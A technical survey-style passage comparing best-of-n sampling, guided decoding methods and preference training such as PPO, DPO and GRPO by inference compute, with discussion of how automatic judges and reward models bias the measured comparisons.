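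The vision-language judge passed correct images from both methods at similar rates, but it passed far more of the wrong images from best-of-16. Another vision-language model had picked each of those images over 15 alternatives, so their mistakes tended to be ones that such models miss. If the judge had passed 18.8% of the wrong images from both methods, it would have put best-of-16 4.2 points behind, close to the human result. Two other vision-language judges, one from another family and one four times as large, showed the same leniency. Across the two human checks, the vision-language judge understated the gap by 8.0 points on average. The detector overstated it by an average of 4.5 points, but that figure is less certain because the overstatement in the second check alone could have been due to chance.

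Automatic judges can also mislead when nobody has selected the images. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on images generated from prompts for a certain number of objects or parts. With every judge set-up they tried, the measured difference between two image generators was 7.5 to 25 points smaller than with human labels. With a third generator included, all four set-ups they tested ranked two of the models in the wrong order, which can happen only if a judge's error rates differ between models. Stronger judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still made these errors in spot checks on the hardest objects.

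### Pickers and judges for text

The same problem appears in text when one model both picks and judges the outputs. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then chose among them itself. As n rose from 1 to 16, the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the share the model accepted and the share that passed grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. If quality were measured by the model's own verdicts, best-of-16 would appear to match a tuned policy that is actually much better, and the estimate of n* would be far too low.

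Noise in the judge's scores can cause part of this inflation. If the scores vary from call to call, the highest of 16 is partly luck, and reusing it to report quality overstates how good the winner is. For normally distributed scores, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. With 16 candidates, κ is 1.77, so if half the variance is noise, the winner on average looks 0.88 standard deviations better than it is.

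Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, remove this error by scoring each candidate several times. They choose the winner using all but one of the scores, evaluate it with the score they left out, and repeat until every score has been left out. They prove that a fixed set of K scores per candidate can give an unbiased estimate only for a picker that uses fewer than K. For a picker that uses all K, one fresh score of the winner is enough. Fresh scores correct for luck but not for systematic errors in the judge's preferences. Avoiding those errors requires a judge that is a different kind of system from the picker and, as the detector showed, from the training reward.

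Researchers also need to test the picker on the task it will perform. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to choose among four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings over the whole dataset, but it captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have made over random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help with choosing between responses to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and two responses got the same score 67% of the time. Asking the model to compare two responses directly recovered 61% of the possible gain, against 21% for separate scores on the same pairs. However, some of the pairs were very easy, and choosing between two responses is easier than choosing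 among many. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, also finds them less reliable when they pick from several candidates than when they assess a single pair.

With a picker like Landesberg's, n* would be large or never reached, even if many of the samples were good answers. Reporting n* for both a practical picker and a perfect one shows how much of the shortfall comes from picking, at least on tasks where someone can check every sample.

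Hand checks should use the responses that best-of-n returned, since accuracy on random samples is a poor guide to accuracy on selected ones. For example, in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searched through up to 16 images and released one only if its score passed a threshold. When they set the threshold using individual images, the released images had an average loss of 0.310 on a scale from 0 to 1, as measured by a separate judge. Setting it with images that the whole search had returned reduced the loss to 0.162.

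Such checks also need enough prompts. Bhatnagar originally planned to collect human labels for only 80. Those labels gave a gap of 1.3 points, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead, which is too wide to show which method was better. Even with 398 prompts, people gave the two images different verdicts on only 96, and only those prompts contribute to the difference. Sending both outputs for a prompt to the same labeller, as Bhatnagar did, keeps differences in labellers' strictness from favouring one method. If the test covers several kinds of prompts, each kind needs enough labels for its own result. Averaging the math and chat results of Ivison and colleagues would have been misleading, because best-of-16 beat PPO on one and lost on the other.

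For open-ended chat, the judge is usually another language model, which has its own biases. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that such judges prefer longer responses and specific details such as citations and numbers, accurate or not. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the preference for length to the amount of information in a response, which judges reward separately from qualities like trustworthiness. Reward models often have the same length bias, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found it to be severe in eight of the ten leading models it examined. A reward model and a separate judge can therefore both favor a long, mediocre response, which would make n* too low. If preference training has made the tuned policy's answers longer, the same bias raises n* instead.

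AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, the benchmark fits a logistic regression to separate the effect of length on the judge's choices from the effect of quality, then calculates the win rate as if both responses were equally long. It also randomises the order of the two responses, because judges can favour a position in the prompt. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), choosing among candidates with a language-model judge still raised the length-controlled win rate, in some cases by a lot.

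*JudgeBench* (2024) avoids a length difference by pairing correct and incorrect responses from the same model, which average 562 and 561 tokens. This works for testing a judge before the comparison, but measuring the exchange rate requires responses from two different policies. Researchers should therefore report the average response length for each policy and calculate n* with and without length control.

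## Best-of-n against RLHF and DPO in language models

Papers often describe best-of-n as a match for preference training. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), for example, calls it comparable to or better than RLHF and DPO, citing some of the experiments below. In those experiments, best-of-n usually gets 16, 64 or 128 samples while the tuned policy gets one. The claim can be true even if best-of-n uses a hundred times as much inference compute, so it means little unless we also know how much inference compute best-of-n needs to match the tuned policy.

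### Best-of-64 and RL in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum using a text-based web browser. Their reference policy learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and optimised against it with both PPO and best-of-n. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because both methods use the same checkpoint and reward model, and people judged the results.

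At 175 billion parameters, best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons with a single answer from the reference policy, while a single answer from the RL policy won 58%. Best-of-n therefore needs fewer than 64 samples to match RL, but the exact number depends on how the win rate grows with n. If the log-odds of winning grow in proportion to log n, best-of-n reaches 58% at about six samples. If they grow like the highest of n normal draws, which gains more from the first few samples, it takes about four. Four to six samples per RL answer is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it is based on only two win rates.

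Each sample is a whole browsing session, while the reward model reads only the question, the answer and its references. Scoring therefore adds little compute, and best-of-n needs roughly four to six times the RL policy's inference compute for the same quality. An estimate based on KL divergence would have been far too high. The RL policy had moved about 12 nats from the reference policy, which corresponds to about 442,000 samples under the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence.

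Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 beat RL:

- More attempts may help simply because they use more inference compute.
- Best-of-n can visit many more websites and then judge with hindsight which visits were useful.
- The reward model learned mostly from answers by the reference policy and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for RL to exploit.
- RL needs careful tuning, and best-of-n doesn't.

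They also tuned the reference policy's training length and temperature, which closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the RL policy. Without this tuning, RL would have looked better than it was.

Combining RL with best-of-n brought little benefit over best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues point out that both methods optimise against the same reward model, which RL in particular can over-optimise, and that RL makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose from. RL was still useful for anyone who could generate only one answer.

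A developer with more inference compute can also spend it on a larger model. Nakano and colleagues varied the size of the policy and reward model together with n, and found three efficient combinations: 760 million parameters with n = 4, 13 billion with n = 16, and 175 billion with n = 64. Each step up uses more than 50 times as much compute but only four times as many samples.

A rough calculation makes the last of these plausible. Assuming normal draws, going from one sample to two adds about 0.18 to the log-odds of winning, while going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.09. Doubling the policy's parameters also added about 0.09 to its reward-model score, which uses the same scale, although that trend was noisy. By n = 64, doubling the samples again therefore helps no more than doubling the policy's parameters.

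### Best-of-128 in the DPO paper

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts and on single-turn dialogue, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons with human-written ones, and PPO's won 57%, each at its best temperature. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-n's. On dialogue, a single answer from a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model was at least as good as best-of-128.

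In tests with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 samples, the gains from best-of-n flattened after roughly 64 to 128, so a DPO model that matches best-of-128 also nearly matches best-of-64. The safest reading for dialogue is that n* is at least 64 and that best-of-n may never match DPO. With a reward model as large as the policy and the text lengths from the earlier FLOP examples, best-of-64 takes as much compute as 110 single samples, and best-of-128 as much as 220.

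These results depend heavily on GPT-4's judgement. Rafailov and colleagues checked it against people's judgement, but only on summaries, and the check didn't include best-of-n. People preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 32% of the time. Best-of-n picks from the SFT model's summaries, so if GPT-4 also undervalued the ones it picks, n* would look too high. Nobody tested this, and the dialogue comparison had no human check.

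The paper also uses best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO on dialogue, because the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than the base model. This substitution is risky, since one RL answer in WebGPT matched the best of perhaps five samples, and in the next experiment PPO did better than best-of-n at any n.

### AlpacaFarm with human and simulated judges

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the methods twice, once with people supplying the preferences and judging the results, and once with language models doing both. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT and collected preferences on 10,000 instructions. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for both PPO and best-of-n. The simulated judge, a pool of 13 prompted language models, agreed with the majority vote of human labellers 65% of the time, about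 as often as an individual labeller did.

The table gives win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. Expert iteration means fine-tuning the SFT model on answers that best-of-n selected.

| Method | Human preferences and judges | Simulated preferences and judges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Expert iteration, one answer | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% | 45.0% |
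| DPO, one answer | not tested | 46.8% |
| PPO, one answer | 55.1% | 46.8% |

The paper labels the best-of-n row in its main results as best-of-1024, but elsewhere it reports 51% for best-of-16 with human preferences and a best n of around 16. The human-preference figure is therefore probably for 16 samples.

With human judges, best-of-n never reached PPO's win rate because more samples eventually made the answers worse, so n* does not exist on these figures. But PPO's 4.4-point lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 9.3 points if the two win rates are treated as independent. With simulated judges, the lead was only 1.8 points, well within the noise.

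Length may also explain some of PPO's lead. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. With human preferences, answers averaged 278 characters for the SFT model, 565 for best-of-16, and 683 for PPO after 40 training steps. Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear whether training improved more important qualities such as factual accuracy.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the preference labels. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, they varied much less than human labels, and the win rate kept rising with n. Best-of-1024 then looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human labels. Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the simulated labels, and 25% was the smallest share that produced over-optimisation. A comparison based on clean synthetic labels can therefore exaggerate what a large n would achieve with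 human labels.

Dubois and colleagues count best-of-16 as 16 times the inference compute of one answer. That figure leaves out scoring and counts the prompt 16 times, although the policy has to process it only once. At the text lengths used earlier, generating the 16 answers takes 11.7 times the compute of generating one. Their reward model started from the SFT model and is the same size, so scoring adds another 16 times, for a total of 27.7.

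PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps of 512 responses, with two rounds of updates per batch. By the earlier formula, that takes as much compute as 330,000 to 660,000 single samples. Best-of-16 would use that much extra compute at inference after 12,000 to 25,000 prompts. The reported running times give a similar estimate. PPO took less than two hours on eight GPUs, while best-of-16 sampling took about four hours for 20,000 prompts, so the two break even at around 11,000 prompts or fewer. This was a small research run, and a larger one would need more prompts to break even.

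Each change in preferences requires more training compute. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents it as an advantage of best-of-n that only the reward model has to be retrained, not the language model. But training a reward model as large as the policy takes three quarters of the compute of one DPO epoch on the same pairs. Best-of-n therefore saves a modest amount of training compute compared with DPO, and more compared with PPO, which has to retrain both models.

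### Newer open models and a common scale

Recent work on open models often uses tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 2,490 competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of a problem's tests that a program passed. The same tests were used to select the best program and to evaluate it, so best-of-n always selected the sample with the highest score.

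On held-out problems from the same dataset, the untrained model passed an average of 31.7% of tests with one program and 41.1% with the best of two. After one pass through the training data, the GRPO model passed 39.7% with one program. Interpolating in log n gives an exchange rate of 1.8, the number of programs the untrained model would need to match that score. Four passes raised the score to 42.8% and the exchange rate to 2.3. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the exchange rates were also 1.8 and 2.3.

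Bagirov and colleagues match the number of samples, not total compute. Faria and Smith come closer with Tülu 3, giving the methods similar inference budgets, but they leave out DPO's training compute. None of the language-model comparisons here matches total compute, so the table below gives only the inference compute that best-of-n needs to match one tuned answer. It includes the results of Ivison and colleagues, whose 13-billion-parameter PPO model lost to best-of-16 on school math and beat it on chat.

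| Comparison | Judge | n* | Compute, in single samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagirov and colleagues, GRPO on programming | tests | about 2 | about 2 |
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO on school math | correct answers | 3–4 (estimate) | 5–7 |
| Nakano and colleagues, RL on long answers | people | 4–6 (estimate) | 4–6 |
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO on chat | language model | above 16 | above 28 |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO on dialogue | GPT-4 | at least 64 | at least 110 |
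| Dubois and colleagues, PPO on instructions | people | not reached | none is enough |

The compute figures assume a reward model as large as the policy, except in the programming and WebGPT rows, where scoring adds little compute. Even where best-of-n does well, it needs at least about two samples to match one answer from the tuned policy, so the tuned policy does better in all these comparisons when each side has only enough compute for one sample. For a developer who serves few prompts, though, training may use more compute than it saves.

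### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Another option is to train the model to write the answers that best-of-n would return. Best-of-n is a reasonable target because it comes close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) also proves that, under certain assumptions, best-of-n approaches the solution of the KL-constrained RL problem as responses get longer.

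One draw from a perfect copy would be worth n samples. For an imperfect copy, the formula for best-of-n's win rate gives the number. With the picker as judge and no ties, a win rate of w against the reference policy is worth

n = w/(1 − w)

samples. A perfect copy of best-of-8 wins 88.9% of the time. If the trained model wins only 80%, one of its draws is worth four samples.

Expert iteration, which fine-tunes on the answers best-of-n selects, falls well short of matching best-of-n itself. In AlpacaFarm it worked best with answers chosen by best-of-16. If the paper's best-of-n result is also for 16 samples, interpolating between the SFT model and best-of-16 puts one sample from the trained model about level with best-of-2 according to human judges and best-of-6 according to simulated judges. The human estimate is barely distinguishable from a single SFT sample, because the win rate rose by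 only 1.4 points, less than the margin of error.

More elaborate methods also use information about the answers that lost. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and the worst of n responses. One part of its loss raises the probability of the best response, as in expert iteration. The other part adjusts how much more likely the best response becomes relative to the worst, and its target comes from best-of-n itself. Recall that best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The log of the multiplier is therefore higher for the best response than for the worst by an average of

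(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18.2 nats for n = 8. DPO's loss has no such stopping point and keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected responses widens. This may help to explain why, in the experiments by Gui and colleagues, DPO could match the BoNBoN model only by also changing the responses in other ways.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* turns the imitation into an RLHF problem. The KL divergence of a policy π from the best-of-n policy is

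KL(π ‖ π_ref) − log n − (n − 1) × (average of log u).

Minimising it is the same as maximising

average of log u − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(n − 1).

This is the usual RLHF objective with the logarithm of the rank as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). The logarithm heavily penalises responses near the bottom of the ranking but hardly separates those near the top. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching the reward model's scale has no effect on the objective. But u is unknown for each response, and estimating it takes further samples from the reference policy.

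Ordinary RLHF can have a similar target to best-of-n if β is chosen to suit n. Faria and Smith show, under strong assumptions, that best-of-n behaves approximately like the RLHF solution with a β that shrinks slowly as n grows. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, matching the average reward of best-of-16 requires a β of about 0.57σ, and matching best-of-128 requires about 0.39σ.

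*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy towards the best-of-n distribution of an "anchor" policy that moves as training progresses. This avoids drawing many samples for each training prompt. With best-of-2 as the target in each round, the gains compound, because the best of two draws from a best-of-2 policy is the best of four from the original. Five perfect rounds would give best-of-32. The loss combines the KL divergence in both directions, so it penalises the policy both for missing responses that best-of-n often returns and for producing responses that best-of-n rarely returns. On Gemma models, BOND did better than other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks.

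Training a model to imitate best-of-n quickly saves more compute than it uses if the imitation works. For example, a method might draw eight responses per training prompt, score them with a reward model as large as the policy, and then train on the best and worst. For each prompt, this takes as much compute as 24 single samples, with 8 each for drawing, scoring and training. Replacing best-of-8 with one draw then saves 15 single samples per prompt, so a single pass of training recovers its compute after the model has served about 1.6 times as many prompts as it trained on. This holds only if the copy is nearly perfect, and a perfect copy also reproduces every mistake the reward model makes when choosing a response.

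### Training a model for use with best-of-n

A developer who plans to use best-of-n needs the best of a model's n answers to be good, while its typical answer matters little. Ordinary RL optimises the typical answer, which seems to have made WebGPT's answers less varied. Nakano and colleagues proposed adapting RL to optimise the result of best-of-n instead.

Bagirov and colleagues do this with a measure called max@k, the average reward of the best of k responses. For each training problem, their model writes several programs. Each program gets credit for the highest reward in every group of k that contains it, instead of for its own reward. The example below is invented and uses four programs with k = 2. Both kinds of credit have their average subtracted, as in GRPO, but are not then divided by the standard deviation.

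| Share of tests passed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credit | −0.425 | −0.225 | +0.075 | +0.575 |
| Max@2 credit | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.017 | +0.150 |

Ordinary RL encourages the program that passes half the tests, while max@2 training slightly discourages it. The two worst programs get equal credit under max@2 because neither raises the score of a pair that includes a better one. The model is therefore penalized little for bad attempts, as long as another attempt is good. Bagirov and colleagues reuse each batch of programs for several updates, so they also correct for how much the policy has changed since it generated the batch.

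The next table converts their results into the equivalent number of samples from the untrained model. For example, 128 programs from the first GRPO model were as good as 83 from the untrained one. All three models had one pass through the training data.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 draw | CodeContests, 128 draws | LiveCodeBench, 1 draw | LiveCodeBench, 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 1.8 | 83 | 1.8 | 100 |
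| GRPO, three updates per batch | 1.9 | 107 | 1.9 | 152 |
| Max@k, three updates per batch | 1.5 | 155 | 1.8 | 175 |

On CodeContests, ordinary RL makes a single sample nearly twice as valuable but makes a set of 128 less valuable than before training. Max@k training gives up some of the single-sample gain and improves the large set. On three other benchmarks, 128 samples from the max@k model did better than 256 from the untrained model. But across all five benchmarks, one sample from the max@k model was worth only 1.5 to 2.5 from the untrained model, so this training doesn't remove the need for best-of-n at inference time.

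The form of the reward mattered even more than the choice between these objectives. When Bagirov and colleagues used GRPO to reward only programs that passed every test, the share of single samples that passed every test fell from 21.1% to 9.2%. When they gave partial credit, it rose to 25.7%. The model before GRPO would therefore beat the one trained without partial credit even with a single sample each.

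Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, take a more general approach. They treat best-of-n, majority voting and similar procedures as functions that turn one policy into another, and weight each training example by how much it would improve the final result. For best-of-n with RL, the weight on a response of rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, the same factor by which best-of-n multiplies its probability. For SFT on problems with one correct answer and a perfect picker, the weight is

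N·p(1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N],

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly in one attempt and N is the planned number of attempts. With N = 16, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 0.93, and one that it solves half the time gets about 0.0002, because sixteen attempts will almost certainly solve it already.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was fine-tuned on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and scored by the number of problems for which at least one of its k answers was correct.

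| Training | 1 answer | 16 answers | 32 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.8% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| Weighted for 16 attempts | 14.5% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Weighted for 64 attempts | 13.5% | 49.4% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

With SFT weighted for 16 attempts, 32 answers do as well as 64 from ordinary SFT, which halves the inference compute without adding training compute. A single answer is slightly worse than one from ordinary SFT. The standard errors are about two percentage points, too large to be sure of the smaller differences in the table. The pattern was similar in RL, where ordinary GRPO solved 35.8% of problems in 32 attempts and GRPO weighted for 16 attempts solved 40.0%.

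These tests all assume that the best sample is always chosen correctly. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested their best-of-n weighting only on a language model that writes protein sequences, with rewards calculated from how strongly a sequence repels water. On one task, a single sample from the model trained for best-of-8 was about as good as the best of 29 from the model trained with ordinary RL, which had settled on a mediocre kind of sequence. On a harder task, a single sample from the best-of-n model was worse than one from the ordinary RL model, but its best of four slightly beat the RL model's best of 32. A formula supplied the reward on both tasks, so the best sample was always identified correctly. A learned reward model can make mistakes, and training a chat model to produce a few outliers could give it more chances to choose badly.

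## Guided search against tuned policies at a fixed budget

Best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that go wrong in the first sentence, and then discards all but one. Guided search scores candidates before they are finished, so it should get more quality from the same FLOPs. But most papers measure this saving against best-of-n, and a method that matches best-of-128 with a sixth of the compute still uses about twenty times as much as one response from a tuned policy. Search must also beat a tuned policy at the same budget to show that it can replace training. The compute figures below again assume a 200-token prompt and 500-token responses, and the unit is one sample from the policy.

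### Choosing among blocks

Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, samples K continuations at every block and keeps the one that a prefix scorer rates highest. There are two ways to train the scorer. The simpler one samples responses from the reference policy, computes the reward for each finished response, and trains the scorer to predict that reward from every point in the text. These targets are noisy because a response that starts well can still end badly. The other method, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of an unfinished response equals the average value one token later, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. It trains the scorer to match its own average prediction one token ahead, and uses the true reward only at the last token.

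Their cleanest test used response length as the reward. A program can count tokens exactly, so this reward has no errors to exploit, although long answers aren't valuable in themselves. The policy and the scorer were both PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. With six candidates per block, CD-Q reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. The simpler recipe did much worse, probably because its predictions were noisier. The similar KL divergences are consistent with the KL formulas if a response took about three blocks, since three choices among six candidates give a total of at most 2.88 nats and best-of-50 gives at most 2.93.

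Blockwise search with K = 6 uses about an eighth as many candidates as best-of-50, but the saving in FLOPs is smaller. Best-of-50 needs no reward model here, because counting tokens takes almost no compute, and it uses as much compute as 36 single samples. Blockwise search needs a scorer as large as the policy. If the scorer keeps its cache, the search uses as much compute as 9.1 single samples, about a quarter of what best-of-50 uses. Without the cache, and with blocks of 32 tokens, the search would use as much as 67 single samples, which is more than best-of-50.

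To test the search on human preferences, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chat replies, and used a larger PaLM 2 model to judge the results. At equal KL, blockwise search beat PPO and IPO (a variant of DPO) by a wide margin but no longer matched best-of-K. On summaries of Reddit posts, it again beat IPO and lost to best-of-K. The prefix scorers may explain the shortfall. On held-out pairs, they agreed with people's choices about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model, and those pairs were finished responses, which should be easier to rank than fragments. Shorter blocks generally made the results worse, but Mudgal and colleagues tested no blocks longer than 32 tokens because those would lose the saving over best-of-K.

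Two further experiments involve DPO. The first compared blockwise search on the reference policy with best-of-K on a model tuned with online DPO, using the same K (4, 8 or 16) for both. The reward was again length. The search produced longer answers at the same KL for every K, and its lead grew with K. Mudgal and colleagues take this to suggest that blockwise search is strictly better than DPO even with a fixed inference budget.

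That conclusion is too strong. At equal K, the search used twice as many FLOPs because it needed a scorer and the DPO side didn't. Length is also a reward that is unusually easy to predict from a partial response. For helpfulness, the equal-K test ran both search and best-of-K on the DPO model with K = 4, and they performed about equally. Nobody tested whether search on the reference policy beats best-of-K on the DPO model for helpfulness.

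The second experiment tested whether tuning reduces the compute that search needs. Blockwise search on the DPO model with K = 8 did about as well as the same search on the reference policy with K = 32, both at a KL of about 5 nats. DPO accounted for half of the KL in the DPO-model search. Measured in FLOPs, search uses as much compute as 12 single samples at K = 8 and 46.3 at K = 32, so tuning saves about 34 samples' worth per prompt. If the DPO training took as much compute as Tülu 3's, the total saving would equal the training compute after about 61,000 prompts.

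The scorer in that experiment was trained without the DPO model. Mudgal and colleagues also used it with two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and blockwise search performed on par with best-of-K. A developer with several models could therefore divide the training compute for one scorer among all of them, whereas PPO and DPO need a new run for each. A comparison that matches total compute would have to specify how many policies share the scorer.

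*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the search effort across parts of the response while keeping the total at the equivalent of 30 samples. At that budget it did better than best-of-30. It also beat fine-tuned models in some tests. But its main result, a gain of more than 33% for Mistral-7B on controlling the sentiment of a text, is relative to SFT, so it doesn't show how the search compares with preference training.

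### Reweighting tokens

Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), by Han and colleagues, adjusts the next-token probabilities at every step of generation. It uses a separate value model, trained on responses that the SFT model generates and a reward model scores, to predict the final score from an unfinished response. At each step, the value model estimates the final score for each of the k most likely next tokens. The algorithm then multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × estimate), using the average of these estimates for tokens outside the top k, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and samples a token.

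Here a larger β means stronger steering, the opposite of β in the RLHF objective. Users can change β for each request, whereas a tuned policy would need another training run to change its steering strength.

Han and colleagues blame PPO's difficulties on training a policy and a value function at the same time, since each has to adapt to the other as it changes. VAS avoids this by keeping the policy fixed. All their tests used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, with GPT-4 as the judge. On summarisation, VAS won 75% of comparisons against the SFT model, 60% against PPO and 49% against best-of-128. On chat, it won 55% against DPO and was about level with best-of-128.

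The VAS paper reports that VAS uses at least six times less compute than best-of-128. The paper doesn't show its calculation, but the figure very likely already assumes a value model as large as the policy. The appendix lists value models of 7 billion parameters for both summarisation and chat, the same size as the policy. With k = 20, VAS uses m + 20m = 21m of compute per token, where m is the compute for one pass through the policy. Best-of-128 uses 128m before scoring, and 128/21 is about 6.1. VAS would use even less compute with a much smaller value model, according to the paper's formulas.

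The formulas from the FLOP section, which count the prompt only once, give nearly the same answer. VAS uses as much compute as 15.6 single samples, and best-of-128 uses 91.7 without scoring, which is 5.9 times as much. Including the reward model for summarisation, which had only 780 million parameters, raises the ratio to 6.8. If best-of-128 needed a reward model as large as the policy, the ratio would be 14. A value model with 1 billion parameters would cut the compute for VAS to that of about 3.1 single samples. Han and colleagues tried one on chat, where it did worse than the larger value model but still won 68% of comparisons with the SFT model. All these compute figures assume that the value model keeps its cache.

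VAS won 55% of comparisons against DPO, but it used about 15.6 times the inference compute of a single DPO answer. That much compute would have been enough to generate about 19 DPO answers and pick one using the chat reward model, which has roughly 0.4 billion parameters. As ranked by that reward model, even the better of two DPO answers would beat a single DPO answer two-thirds of the time. The win rate would be lower with GPT-4 as the judge, but it is doubtful that VAS's five-point advantage would hold at a matched budget. The DPO baseline was also tuned over only three learning rates and one value of β. And the reward model was an existing public one, so it may have introduced preferences that were absent from the DPO model's training data.

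The comparison with PPO is fairer because one version of it matches inference FLOPs. Han and colleagues ran a tree search on the PPO model, with settings chosen to use as much compute as VAS. VAS's average win rate on summaries fell only from 60% to 57%, so matching the budget didn't remove its advantage, at least with this kind of search. The weak point of the comparison is PPO's training. Han and colleagues tried three strengths of KL penalty for summarisation, and for chat they tried three codebases and more than 20 combinations of settings without getting a good model.

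VAS also kept more of the original model's other abilities. When DPO and VAS had the same win rate on the HH dataset, accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions was 25.9% for DPO and 31.1% for VAS, compared with 33.8% for the SFT model.

One result here seems to conflict with Controlled Decoding, in which Mudgal and colleagues also tried token-by-token steering and found that it barely improved on the baselines on the HH dataset. One possible reason is that their scorer estimated the value of every possible next token in one call. Han and colleagues tested such a scorer and found its estimates unreliable for rare tokens, because the training data contain few examples of them. Results improved a lot when they let the scorer influence only the most likely tokens, but a value model that judged candidates one by one was still better.

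### Steering with a tuned model

A pair of models can also act as the scorer. DPO's derivation treats the log-ratio between the tuned policy's probability and the reference policy's as a reward. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) applies this to single tokens. It runs the DPO model and the SFT model side by side and favours tokens that DPO made more likely, which moves the answer further in the direction of training. It needs no reward model, but its two passes per token use as much compute as two ordinary DPO answers, so the natural baseline is the better of two answers from the DPO model. Results with PPO models were mixed, which the paper attributes to PPO training not preserving the gap between the two models' probabilities that the method uses.

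The tuned model in the pair can be much smaller than the policy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, build on speculative sampling, a standard way to speed up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts each token with probability

min(1, π_large/π_draft),

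and after a rejection the algorithm draws a replacement from a distribution that makes up the difference. The text then follows exactly the distribution of the large model.

Li and colleagues tune the draft model with DPO and leave the large one alone. Under the standard rule this would be useless, since the checks would remove whatever DPO had added. They would also reject most proposals. In one pair of models, tuning the draft cut the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%. The new rule therefore compares the large model with the draft model as it was before DPO:

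min(1, π_large/π_draft before DPO).

Tokens that DPO favoured now appear more often among the proposals, and the check no longer penalises them for it. If the draft model were exactly the ideal solution to its own RLHF problem, the output would follow the large model's ideal solution, which nobody has trained.

With Llama-3-8B and a draft model of 0.5 billion parameters, the method scored 6.14, as judged by a separate reward model, and best-of-10 scored 6.37. A public PPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 5.62 and a public DPO version 4.85, which Li and colleagues present as a win over RLHF-trained models. But a single answer from the untuned Llama-3-8B scored 5.63. By this measure, PPO barely changed the score and DPO lowered it, so n* is 1 for both. A useful test would compare the method with a version of the large model tuned on the same preference data as the draft model.

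The count of model calls also understates the method's compute. The method needed 86 passes through the large model for 128 tokens, fewer than ordinary generation, but each pass processes several proposed tokens. If the draft model proposed four at a time, the large model would process about 345 tokens to produce 128. With both versions of the draft model included, the total would be around three times the compute of a single sample, still well below best-of-10. Measured time also falls between the two, at 10.7 seconds per response compared with 6.5 for one ordinary answer and 58 for best-of-10.

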